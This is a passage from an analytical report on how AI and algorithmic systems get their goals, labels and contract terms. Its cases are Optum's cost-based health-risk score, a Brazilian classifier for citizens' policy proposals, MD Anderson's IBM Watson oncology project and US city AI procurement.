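Even if the programme was also meant to save money, total cost was not the best target for that. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Any savings therefore have to come from avoidable costs. The patients in the total-cost model's top 3% accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for the model that predicted those costs directly. Even the chronic-conditions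 model almost matched the total-cost model, with 18.2%.

None of these labels measures benefit, which is what the health systems wanted. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose care will be very expensive but who can hardly benefit from a care coordinator. Someone who has just started taking insulin may benefit much more from a coordinator, even if their care costs much less.

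A study covered 9,266 adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by that risk, while another switched to ranking them by how much the clinics' care programme was likely to reduce it. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected from the comparison with the other group, and the effects were similar across racial groups.

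This is some evidence against the assumption that the patients at highest risk benefit most, but I would not rely on the size of the effect. The clinics and Waymark, the company running the programme, chose which clinics would switch. Waymark earns its money from shared savings, and its staff took part in the research. The numbers are also a little odd, because only 31% of the patients took part and the reported effect among them accounts for about 64 of the 92 visits. The rest would have to come from patients who never took part, which may mean that the two groups of clinics differed in other ways.

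### What happened after 2019

On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue carrying the study, two New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms, as Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

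It is much less clear whether the vendors changed their labels. Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that he had helped the manufacturer rebuild its algorithm without pay, but did not know whether it was now selling the new version or the original (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*). He also said that none of the companies with cost-predicting scores had publicly disavowed them. He was firmer in his written statement, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), where he wrote that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", though he did not name them. Two years later, Sheth and colleagues still described predicted cost or use of hospital care as the typical basis for choosing patients.

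Obermeyer wanted public programmes to use their buying power to make developers state what their algorithms predict. Developers could no longer sell a cost forecast as a measure of "health risk" or "health needs", as he said many did. Buyers would also test the predictions on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge. The labelling rule seems especially useful to me, because a hospital offered a "predicted spending score" might well question using it to choose patients for extra nursing.

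In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under the Affordable Care Act that prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Health organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, and had until 1 May 2025 to comply. The American College of Radiology warned at the time that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made enforcement less certain. A court struck down some other parts of the rule in October 2025, but HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest remains in force.

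HHS has also stopped using disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. A badly chosen label can have this effect. The cost model did not use race, and nobody has shown that its developers meant to disadvantage Black patients, so a complaint would have to rest largely on the unequal results.

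### Later audits

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish the patients' records, so they released synthetic data that imitates them. Other researchers have used the case to develop ways of catching or limiting label bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, presents a method that identified the biased cost label with a sample size of just 1,024. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* finds that when cost is the only label available, leaving out some of the model's inputs can make its choices fairer and more accurate about need.

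The most detailed re-audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), converted the commercial scores in the synthetic data into predictions of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, against an actual average of 1.36. The paper then sorted patients into five groups with similar medical histories. The score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in the sickest group, which held about a third of the patients. It overestimated illness in the four healthier groups, so the errors cancelled out in the overall average.

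This partly explains the racial gap. About 49% of the Black patients' records fell into the sickest group, where the score underestimated everyone's illness, compared with 33% of the White patients'. But even within the same group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two new models that differed only in their label. The one that predicted chronic conditions had no detectable racial gap within any group, although a small gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. The one that predicted cost also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, a fault the original study had not examined. These figures come from synthetic data and may not hold for the real patients. The audit was possible only because the data included a measure of health as well as cost.

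## Requirements left unwritten in Brazil's citizen-proposal classifier

The vendor of the health-risk scores already had the data for a better target. By contrast, a team in Brazil that wanted to sort citizens' proposals by theme first had to find out what counted as a theme, and it was never clear who could tell them.

The proposals come from Brasil Participativo, a website the federal government opened in 2023 for citizens to submit and vote on ideas for public policy. Its first big consultation, on the government's plan for 2024 to 2027, drew 8,254 proposals. Ministries checked the feasibility of the 20 most popular in each policy area and the 50 most popular overall. The final tally in Governo Federal's *Um planejamento de governo com a impressão digital do povo brasileiro* (2023) covers 528 proposals, about 6% of the total. By March 2026 the platform's database held more than 60,000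 proposal records. A program that sorted proposals by theme might let officials deal with many more of them, and might also help recommend proposals to citizens.

In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) traced how this program got its requirements from January 2025 to March 2026. They reconstructed the project's history from 43 artifacts, including task-tracker entries, code changes, presentations and meeting notes. They then interviewed six participants for about an hour each and asked them to correct that history. Five worked on the delivery side, and the other had directed the government body that requested the platform.

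The first author, who conducted all the interviews and most of the analysis, was an engineer on the team. This gave the researchers records that outsiders rarely see, but colleagues may have softened their criticism, as Passi's colleagues did at CarCorp. A second researcher reviewed the interview coding, which led to 19 changes. Even so, seven of the 13 episodes in the final history rest mainly on the artifacts, and the researchers interviewed no citizens or ministry managers.

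### What the team wrote down

Ferreira and colleagues count as a requirement any condition the classifier had to meet for people to accept, integrate or use it, whether or not anyone wrote it down. This definition is broader than R in Zave and Jackson's formula because it includes conditions on the software itself. They also distinguish between acceptance, evaluation and success criteria. For example, a hypothetical team might accept a release once it returns a category for every proposal, evaluate it by how often an expert would choose the same category, and call the project a success if ministries answer more proposals.

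| Type | What it states | Reconstructed | Formally recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement | What the system must do | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirement | Qualities or limits the system must respect | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criterion | When people accept an output or deliverable | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criterion | How people assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| Success criterion | What makes the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
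| Total | | 95 | 38 |

The study's title slightly overstates this result. All 95 items left some trace in the artifacts, and the researchers called an item formal only if it was explicit in a task-tracker entry or a meeting note, so a quality measure that appeared only in the team's code would count as unwritten. But the researchers also found 21 more requirements and criteria in interviews, and including them lowers the recorded share from 40% to 33%.

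The missing success criteria matter more than the exact percentage. The team recorded over half of its acceptance criteria, mostly checks that the software worked, but never formally recorded what would make the work worth doing.

### How the team arrived at its categories

The team began with topic modelling, which needs no categories in advance. The software turns each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups proposals with similar numbers, and describes each group by its most characteristic words. In *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals* (Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues, 2025), the best settings produced 56 topics. The team chose the settings using a score that gave 80% of its weight to how well the words in a topic belonged together and 20% to how varied the topics were. No one had said what score would be good enough, and the team came to think that managers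 would struggle to make sense of so many machine-generated topics.

Staff also tried to write a dictionary of categories themselves. The delivery coordinator recalled that it passed between the government body, the technical team and the moderators, and seemed nearly finished when it was rejected as "not at all what I want, from a business point of view". People disagreed about what the categories were for and who had the authority to define them, so more data would not have solved the problem.

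The team asked for an existing vocabulary and got the VCGE, a list of subjects that the federal government uses to label its documents and websites. The former director said the government body had suggested it as the best-organised vocabulary available at the time, though the body did not think it was good. The VCGE covered every agency and subject, managers knew its terms, and the team could explain where the themes came from. But the former director called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen".

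Its designers had not intended that. According to the Ministério do Planejamento's *Vocabulário Controlado de Governo Eletrônico* (2016), the vocabulary was meant partly for communicating with citizens, in everyday words that non-specialists could apply. *O vocabulário controlado do Governo Eletrônico* (Gama and Rodrigues, 2018) examined an earlier use, in which officials with no specific training in the vocabulary sorted citizens' requests for public information. The sorting went rather badly, with several federal universities putting nearly all their requests under "Education". That label is hardly wrong for a request to a university, but it does little to distinguish between requests.

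At first the team used the VCGE only to steer the topic model, by doubling the weight of official terms. Agreement between the topics and the official categories rose from 0.21 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The clustering paper argued that this alignment would make the participation process more legitimate because citizens would see the government filing their ideas correctly. This was a domain assumption, and there is no sign that anyone checked it with citizens.

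By August 2025 the team was moving to supervised training, with the VCGE categories as the target. It did so partly because managers already used those names and partly because it could now calculate accuracy, which is hard for topics with no right answers.

### What 66% accuracy measured

Experts had little time to label examples, so the team used Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, to categorize about 10,000 proposals, which took around 95 minutes. Ferreira and Rocha (2025) report in *From Pre-labeling to Production* that the trained classifier matched Gemma's category for about 66% of 2,000 test proposals.

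The team used Gemma's labels for about six months before checking them against human judgement. In October 2025, three experts independently labelled 200 proposals. At least two of them agreed on the category for 159 proposals, and Gemma had chosen that category for only 80 of those (50.3%).

This leaves the classifier's accuracy against the experts almost unknown. If the sample is typical, then out of 100 proposals Gemma is right about 50 and the classifier agrees with Gemma on 66. If those 66 include all 50 of Gemma's mistakes, the classifier is right only 16 times. If they include all 50 of Gemma's correct answers, and the classifier is also right every time it disagrees with Gemma, it is right 84 times. The classifier's accuracy is probably well inside that range, but the 66% agreement rate is not an estimate of it.

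The experts also disagreed with each other. Two of them usually chose the same category, but the third often differed, and 41 of the 200 proposals had no majority label. Some proposals were ambiguous. The former director also pointed out that almost every proposal involves several policies, so two people asked for a single label could reasonably choose different ones.

Better labels would have fixed only part of the problem. The specification (S) was to give each proposal its correct VCGE category, and the requirement (R) was for officials to make better use of what citizens sent them. The domain assumption (K) linking them was that sorting proposals by VCGE category would help officials analyse and answer them. Accuracy measures only how well the classifier met S. A political scientist on the product side told Ferreira and colleagues that the VCGE vocabulary had mainly helped to "unlock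 the project" and had not changed how domain experts judged the results.

The team sometimes put usefulness ahead of the classifier's scores. The largest category had 1,642 training examples, while the three smallest had 23 in total, which made the small ones very hard for the classifier to learn. Merging rare categories into broader ones would have helped, but Ferreira and Rocha say the team kept them separate because analysts and political scientists valued the detail.

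### Approval without a sponsor

The government funds the platform's development through an agreement with the University of Brasília, but nobody in government had asked for a classifier. *Colaboração multissetorial para desenvolvimento e manutenção de soluções tecnológicas de participação* (Aguiar, Alves and colleagues, 2024) lists seven initial requirements for the platform, including voting, heavy traffic and measuring participation, but none concerns sorting proposals by theme. The delivery team proposed the AI work later, and the former director said that the government body "just gave the OK".

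Ferreira and colleagues call this endorsement, meaning approval. Sponsorship is the continued effort of someone who can prioritize a project and remove obstacles. To illustrate the difference, the delivery coordinator said the team negotiated for a long time to get graphics processors, the chips that usually run AI models, from the state-owned company that hosts the platform. A WhatsApp feature reportedly got its contract quickly once a new administration made it the top priority. The coordinator had an interest in telling the story this way, and the obstacles to getting the processors may not all have been political.

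The classifier had been developed on lab machines with specialised processors, but the ones expected for deployment never came. The team therefore had to make the classifier run on ordinary processors, a requirement that became pressing only when they tried to connect it to the platform. Other requirements came up in the same way. The product team expected three categories for each proposal, each with its own score, but received one category with three scores. Labelling the proposals already on the platform meant writing to a government database for which the team had no credentials.

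One design used two models, one for common categories and one for rare ones. Each was at least 75% accurate when tested separately, but when the team simulated real use, their combined accuracy was 53%. The first model was overconfident and classified proposals that should have gone to the second.

Probably not all of this had to wait for integration. The project's records from onboarding include the limits of the computing environment, but nobody turned them into a requirement. A sample output would probably have revealed the mismatch over categories. Ferreira and colleagues accept that some late changes only corrected defects or decisions that nobody had thought through.

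### "A high hit rate"

The political scientist on the product side had expected "a high hit rate" from the classifier, but admitted that nobody had defined one. The technical team could report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds, but the other staff learned very little from it. They preferred to look at examples and check whether each proposal belonged under its theme. Domain experts who examined a sample found the classification "still very far off", but did not say how far off would be acceptable.

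Before any solution went live, someone also had to judge, as a political matter, whether it was mature enough not to damage the platform's credibility. The team considered one solution ready when the electoral calendar blocked its deployment, but had never measured readiness, so it had little evidence to offer anyone who disagreed.

Nobody evaluated whether the classification was useful to its intended recipients, and it may not have reached them. Ferreira and Rocha wrote in 2025 about a recent "production service", but the later study found no evidence that the supervised classifier had gone live on the government's platform. Some of the staff evidently used "production" to mean a service running in the lab.

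### Could the team have settled its goals first?

Ferreira and colleagues argue that experiments are a legitimate way to find out what people want. Staff who could not describe a useful category could still reject a bad one when they saw it. Experiments could also set a standard to meet. In a separate project on Brazil's climate plan, a ministry agreed with the themes produced by a prototype built on commercial AI services, and the team then used that output as the standard for its own models. The researchers suggest adding a "requirement revealed" field to experiment reports so that these discoveries are not lost.

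The older advice, as in CRISP-DM, is to set goals first, and Amsterdam set the criteria for its welfare-fraud model in advance. This guards against standards slipping later. The climate prototype shows another danger, that a team copying an output it likes may also copy its mistakes.

The Brazilian evidence supports a weaker claim than the researchers make, namely that people need something concrete to react to, though not necessarily a model. The category dictionary that drew a firm rejection was a written list. In an interview, the former director looked at a table of results and asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" Several labels per proposal had apparently come up before, and the interviewer may have influenced the reaction, but a single table was enough to start a discussion of the subject. A hundred proposals sorted by hand might have done the same in January 2025. One project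 also cannot show that asking first would have failed, since the team was testing its topics before anyone had settled who would use them.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend that projects name an owner for the vocabulary and a sponsor for deployment before modelling starts, and give the people who write the proposals a way to be heard. They also want early agreement on how domain experts will review samples, with an explicit threshold and a plan for evaluation in use.

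This division seems right, because a team may well have to learn by trial which categories work, but no experiment can decide who chooses them or what officials will do with the sorted proposals. The team could have asked the government both questions before running its first topic model. Even learning that no ministry cared enough to answer would have been useful.

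## What MD Anderson's contracts for IBM Watson specified

The Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool for recommending cancer treatments, had signed contracts, an influential leader and plenty of money, whereas the Brazilian classifier had no sponsor and no written measure of success. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid outside firms $62.1 million for the tool between 2012 and 2016, but had agreed not to use the resulting system on patients.

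IBM supplied the technology from Watson, the computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The tool would read patients' records alongside medical literature and research data, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. Lynda Chin, who chaired MD Anderson's genomic medicine department, conceived the project and led it until she left in April 2015. Most public information about the contracts comes from auditors at the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson. They reviewed the project's purchasing in autumn 2016, and the university published their report on 31 January 2017.

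### A worldwide goal

McCallion (2017) reports in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* that the auditors recorded Chin's ultimate goal as "to elevate the standard of cancer care world-wide". The trade magazine CIO describes the goal more concretely, as using the tool to help community oncologists provide the same level of care as MD Anderson's own doctors.

MD Anderson's publicity presented its own doctors as the tool's first users. MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) promised that they would "soon" use it, starting with leukaemia, and said the centre hoped to extend it to every clinic. A photo caption in Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) describes a leukaemia specialist using Watson while consulting with patients and colleagues. But the auditors found that the system was not in clinical use as of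 September 2016, so the photograph probably shows a test or a demonstration.

Specialists at MD Anderson already know what MD Anderson would recommend, so the tool could help them mainly by saving reading time or finding trials they had missed. A doctor at a small hospital might learn much more from it, but only if it could read that hospital's records and its advice suited the patients and treatments there. In Zave and Jackson's formula, these two conditions are domain assumptions (K), and testing them meant trying the tool outside MD Anderson.

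### How the spending reached $62 million

The first contract with IBM, signed in June 2012, was worth $2.4 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. MD Anderson extended it 12 times, and IBM had received about $39 million by the end of August 2016. The consulting firm PwC received between $21 million and $23 million, depending on the press account, to write a business plan for the product and connect it to hospital databases. The $62.1 million total for outside firms excludes MD Anderson's internal costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*.

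Almost all of this spending went ahead without approval from the Board of Regents, which governs the university system. The technology news site Ars Technica reports that some fees were just below the threshold for board approval. MD Anderson's threshold was $5 million in October 2016, after these contracts, but it may have been different earlier (University of Texas System, 2017). If all of IBM's money came through the first contract and its 12 extensions, they averaged $3 million each. When a threshold applies to each agreement separately, a very large project split across several agreements can avoid board approval, even if nobody intends it to.

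Buying in stages can also be prudent, because a hospital that is unsure whether a new technology will work can start with a small contract and stop if the results are poor. But this protects the hospital only if someone checks the results of each stage before paying for the next.

The auditors looked at six purchases, worth $51.4 million in total, that MD Anderson had made without competitive bidding. Two lacked the formal justification and approval that such purchases require. In another case, Chin had signed a change order, which alters an existing contract, without the authority to do so. She told Xconomy that this was "genuinely a mistake" and that staff soon noticed and corrected it (Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). The auditors concluded that MD Anderson's standard procedures were sufficient but that staff had not applied them consistently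 to this project (University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report Fiscal Year 2017*, 2017).

The project also bypassed the hospital's normal IT approval process. Chin argued that it was research, telling Xconomy, "It's an experiment." The auditors found MD Anderson's rules somewhat ambiguous but concluded that the IT department should have overseen the work. The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017) discusses the same question about AI systems in general.

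The classification affects what counts as success. An experiment can succeed by showing whether an idea works, but a hospital IT system has to keep working with the hospital's other systems. Chin pointed out that the chief information officer, his deputy and the chief technology officer all took part in weekly project meetings, and said they should have objected if they disagreed with her. The project had access to people who knew the hospital's systems, but no formal process required their approval.

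### Paying for work that no longer matched the contract

The auditors found that MD Anderson had paid invoices in full "regardless of whether contracted services were delivered as agreed upon", as quoted in DataBahn's *MD Anderson Cancer Center Spent $62.1 Million on a failed IBM Watson*. Chin called this inaccurate, saying that the contractors had met their deliverables and that MD Anderson had reviewed the work before paying. She said the deliverables "weren't exactly identical" to what the contract had specified 18 months earlier, but she considered this normal for an innovation project.

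William McRaven, the university system's chancellor, acknowledged the auditors' finding but wrote that the goals of research and development work inevitably shift, which often makes the original deliverables "moot". He added, however, that the records were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met the revised milestones.

Chin may well be right that the contractors did what the team asked of them. Suppose a contract calls for a working adviser for one kind of leukaemia by month 18, and in month 10 the team asks for five more kinds instead. By month 18 the contractor has missed the written deliverable but may have done everything the team asked. Unless someone has amended the contract, the person approving the invoice has to rely on the project leader's word, and an auditor three years later has even less evidence. A one-page amendment stating the new deliverable and who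 would test it would have let the work change direction without losing the acceptance criterion.

According to Ars Technica, MD Anderson also did not pay invoices consistently or on time, and it spent donations before they arrived, leaving the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

### More cancers, no outside pilots and a new records system

The tool at first covered only myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of disorders in which the bone marrow makes faulty blood cells. After eight months the project added five types of leukaemia, and two years later it added lung cancer. Rob Merkel, who ran IBM's oncology business, told the Wall Street Journal that the focus had changed because the project was in an "evaluation phase".

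Adding lung cancer was a large change, since it has its own drugs, tests and clinical trials. The requirement therefore changed several times, and the paperwork did not keep up. None of the press accounts of the audit mentions a rule requiring the tool to be in use for one disease before work started on the next. Such a rule might have held back useful research, but it would have shown much earlier whether the tool could reach a clinic.

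The initial plan was to test the tool at two other hospitals. PwC's contract included these pilots, but MD Anderson did not enforce the requirement, and they never happened. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Chin attributed this to a lack of interest among partner hospitals. If so, their reluctance was important evidence about the goal, because a tool cannot raise the standard of care at hospitals that do not want it. MD Anderson could have treated this as a reason to stop, or at least to find out what those hospitals did want.

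In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its old electronic records system, ClinicStation, with a commercial one called Epic. Nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with Epic, so it had no access to new patient records. Its information about drug protocols and clinical trials was also out of date. As with Jackson's lift, the problem came from a change in the software's surroundings.

The contracts seem not to have required that the tool keep working when the hospital's records system changed, or to have made a named party responsible for this, since the press accounts mention no such term. MD Anderson had reason to want one long before it switched to Epic, because the tool was supposed to help other hospitals, and they would not all have used ClinicStation. If the contracts had required the tool to read records from at least one other system, MD Anderson would have been better prepared for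 both the pilots and its own switch.

IBM ended its support for the pilot and demonstration versions on 1 September 2016. Its agreement with the university stated that the system "is not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited using it to treat patients.

### Did the technology fail?

The auditors reviewed contracts and purchasing, but did not examine project management or how the system was developed. Their audit therefore cannot settle whether the project was a failure of Watson, as many people remember it. They warned readers not to take their findings as "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system". CIO reported that an outside consultant was reviewing those separately.

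Some evidence suggests that the tool worked. Cancer doctors told the auditors that an internal pilot on lung cancer had "achieved an accuracy of prediction near 90 percent", though the tool needed significant updating before they could test it further. IBM said that the recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time, according to a Forbes report quoted by Best Practice AI. IBM also called the project a success and said MD Anderson "likely could have" deployed the tool if it had chosen to. Chin, too, considered it a technical success. But IBM and Chin both had reputations at stake, and the auditors were only repeating what staff told them. IBM's claim is also hard to reconcile with its own agreement that the system was not ready, unless the only obstacles were the outdated data and the new records system.

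A 90% rate of agreement with MD Anderson's experts does little to show whether the tool would have improved care elsewhere. Suppose community oncologists already choose the treatment those experts would choose for 85 patients out of 100. If they followed a tool that agreed with the experts 90% of the time, five more patients would get the experts' choice. If the doctors already agreed with the experts on 93 patients, three fewer would. Real doctors would combine the tool's advice with their own judgement, and some disagreements with the experts would be far more dangerous than others. Agreement is also only a proxy for better treatment, which is what patients need. A pilot at another hospital could have tested much of this.

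The contracts may also have failed to make payment depend on clinical use, but that is probably not the main problem. The lack of such a condition would fit how the money was spent, and press accounts of the audit don't mention one, though that does not prove there was none. The contracts did specify deliverables, including outside pilots, and MD Anderson paid in full without reliably checking that it had received them. It might have done the same under a contract that required clinical use.

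IBM could also have objected to such a condition, because putting the tool into use depended partly on MD Anderson, which chose when to change its records system and whether to involve its IT department. A vendor that had to wait for clinical use before getting paid would have carried the risk of its customer's decisions. The two sides could have split this risk, for instance by holding back part of the fee until another hospital had tried the tool on its own records. (Paying by results can create problems of its own, as Medicare's WISeR pilot does by giving vendors a share of refused spending.)

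The two explanations are compatible, but they account for different things. Weak control of the contracts explains fairly well how MD Anderson could spend $62.1 million without anyone establishing whether the tool helped patients. It doesn't show that the tool would have helped them. If the tool was poor, a better contract could not have made it work, but it might have let MD Anderson find out after spending $5 million or $10 million.

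MD Anderson said it had put the project on hold when appropriate and would seek competitive bids to see how far the industry had progressed. IBM could bid again under the university's request for proposals. MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho, who is married to Chin, told staff that the pause would allow time for "a more mature commercialization plan". MD Anderson had hired PwC to write a business plan for the product.

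### Watson for Oncology was a different product

People often confuse the Oncology Expert Advisor with Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and sold to hospitals in several countries. IBM told the health news site STAT that Chin's work was separate. In early 2017, Watson for Oncology looked like the more successful of the two, and CIO wrote that it was "doing just fine".

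In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson for Oncology. According to the documents, IBM's engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system on a small number of hypothetical patients instead of real patients' records. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, the division behind the product, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

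MD Anderson (2013) described a system that would draw on real patients' notes and test results, so the training on hypothetical patients is not evidence against MD Anderson's tool. Its reliance on real patients' data is also why the change of records system damaged it so much.

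## How governments buy AI and what oversight the contracts secure

MD Anderson made most of its purchases for the cancer tool without competitive bidding. US cities also have bidding rules, but much of the AI they use never goes through a competition, often within the rules. Without a competition, the city may never write the documents that would normally state what a system is for, how well it must work and who may check it.

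For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in IT or innovation departments. They also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get. All seven cities used AI from outside suppliers, for purposes such as detecting gunshots and routing school buses, and five could not build their own.

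The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large ones, and they interviewed no vendors or residents. The study is therefore better evidence of how purchases go wrong than of how often they do.

### From solicitation to contract

A fully competitive purchase usually had six steps. The central ones were the request for proposals, the scoring of vendors' replies, and the contract. Liz, a procurement specialist, showed the researchers how her city had scored an earlier IT purchase. Ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. In some cities the council also had to approve the contract.

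A city could write an objective, a performance test or an audit right into several of these documents.

| Stage | What the city could write in | What the interviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The system's purpose and the people it affects | Some cities' risk assessments needed only a statement of purpose |
| Request for proposals | The objective, the success metric and questions about training data and testing | Some cities added questions from a shared factsheet, but vendors often declined to answer |
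| Scoring and demonstration | A trial on the city's own cases | Vendors reported results on their own data, which made them hard to compare |
| Contract | An acceptance criterion, audit rights and a duty to fix faults | Cities often did not renegotiate after problems appeared |
| Use | A schedule of checks and a named person to do them | Vendors often supplied no evaluations after deployment |

The trial is the hardest of these to arrange. Cities had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind paywalls. Until then, staff relied on what the vendor chose to show them, and sales demonstrations strongly influenced what they believed the products could do. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but only after the system had caused harm.

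The cities' ordinary IT reviews did not fill the gap because they covered matters such as security, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems, and generally assumed that correctly programmed software would do its job. This assumption is reasonable for a payroll program but not for a statistical model. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give people false information.

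Asking for performance figures helped only if somebody could interpret them. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said her department asked vendors for a model's R-squared value, the share of variation in an outcome that the model explains, but did not know what value would be good enough. She wanted clear thresholds, but the shared guidance deliberately left those to each city, so a city could collect the figure without having a threshold to compare it with.

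Cities and vendors both have standard contracts written by their lawyers. The cities' versions typically covered data security and data ownership. Some cities were adding terms from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that publishes a ready-made addendum for AI contracts. The addendum requires vendors to plan for incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities intended to select the terms they cared about most.

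None of this helps a city that accepts the vendor's terms of service unchanged, because it then has only the rights the vendor chose to offer. Even a negotiated contract can leave out something basic. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract limited it to five support calls.

Staff also disagreed about who should check a system once it was in use. Seven of the 19 thought that performance monitoring and audits were the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report bad results. Four others had evaluated systems themselves. Hana's city wanted to know whether its gunshot detector was still working well. The vendor supplied no evaluations or advice on how to do them, so her department had to invent its own metrics.

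### Purchases that avoid a competition

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a formal competition, though they give no count. An employee can put a cheap subscription on a city purchasing card or sign up for a free service. A company or university may donate a system. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

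Olivia, a procurement director, explained that cost thresholds are meant to sort purchases by risk, using dollar value as the measure. This works tolerably for school buses, where a bad purchase mainly wastes money, but the harm an AI system can do has little to do with its price. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

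In Adrian's city, departments could buy tools below the threshold without telling the IT department, which sometimes found out only afterwards. One employee said their city had never bought any AI, but colleagues there said it had. Mari's city was stricter and put even donations through a central review, with a contract and a description of the work.

Cities can also acquire AI through contracts they signed years ago for something else. Vendors added AI features to existing products, and some would not let cities turn them off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Software that a city's whole administration runs on is much harder to give up.

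Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, found similar gaps in other countries. They examined two checklists for public buyers, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and talked to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They describe a parking study in which a vendor filmed a city square in a historically over-policed neighbourhood and analysed the footage with AI. Because the study covered only one square, it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. Pilots are small by design, so a city may first try a technology under its weakest purchasing rules.

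Another official described an agency that had set out to buy case management software to help caseworkers assess welfare claims. Nobody had AI in mind at the start, so the AI-specific checks never applied. But the product used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw the claims, which could affect the outcome.

A purchasing checklist also doesn't cover AI that the government builds itself. A government attorney said this had been a significant obstacle in Brazil, where the public sector develops most of its AI in-house. Such a checklist might not have covered the classifier for citizens' proposals either, because a university team built it under a funding agreement.

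Three of the seven US cities tried to close these gaps with an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which could also cover free and cheap tools. The review's value depended on the reviewer's authority. In one city the council had made the review mandatory, so when a vendor told the reviewer, Rebecca, that basic performance information was "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere could not reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

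### What a checklist can miss

Zick and colleagues also doubt that a generalist can use a technical checklist well. They compare it to a pilot's flight checks, which remind an expert what to look at but would not let a passenger fly the plane. To test this, they asked a Harvard research lab to find ways of obeying the World Economic Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. The lab mostly succeeded by reading the requirements narrowly. For example, a vendor of software that prioritizes people for vaccination could report the age, sex and race of the people in its training data. An official might accept this and never ask how many had weak immune systems.

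Canada's checklist calls for testing for "unintended data biases", and a vendor might respond by showing equal accuracy for every group. Suppose that software for predicting reoffending is wrong about 10 in every 100 Black defendants and 10 in every 100 White defendants. If it wrongly labels those Black defendants dangerous and those White defendants safe, it treats the groups unequally despite being equally accurate for both. An official who asked for each group's rates of the two kinds of error would see the problem.

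Both checklists recommend monitoring after purchase, but neither specifies what to measure or how often. That leaves the details to the contract, where a busy buyer may omit them.

### What US federal contracts must now contain

Federal purchasing rules do not bind cities, though several of the employees had borrowed ideas from a Biden-era memorandum on buying AI. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The new memorandum applies to contracts solicited from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts renewed under an option from then on.

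Agencies must identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases" and judge, as far as they can, whether any is high-impact. A use is high-impact if the system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to housing.

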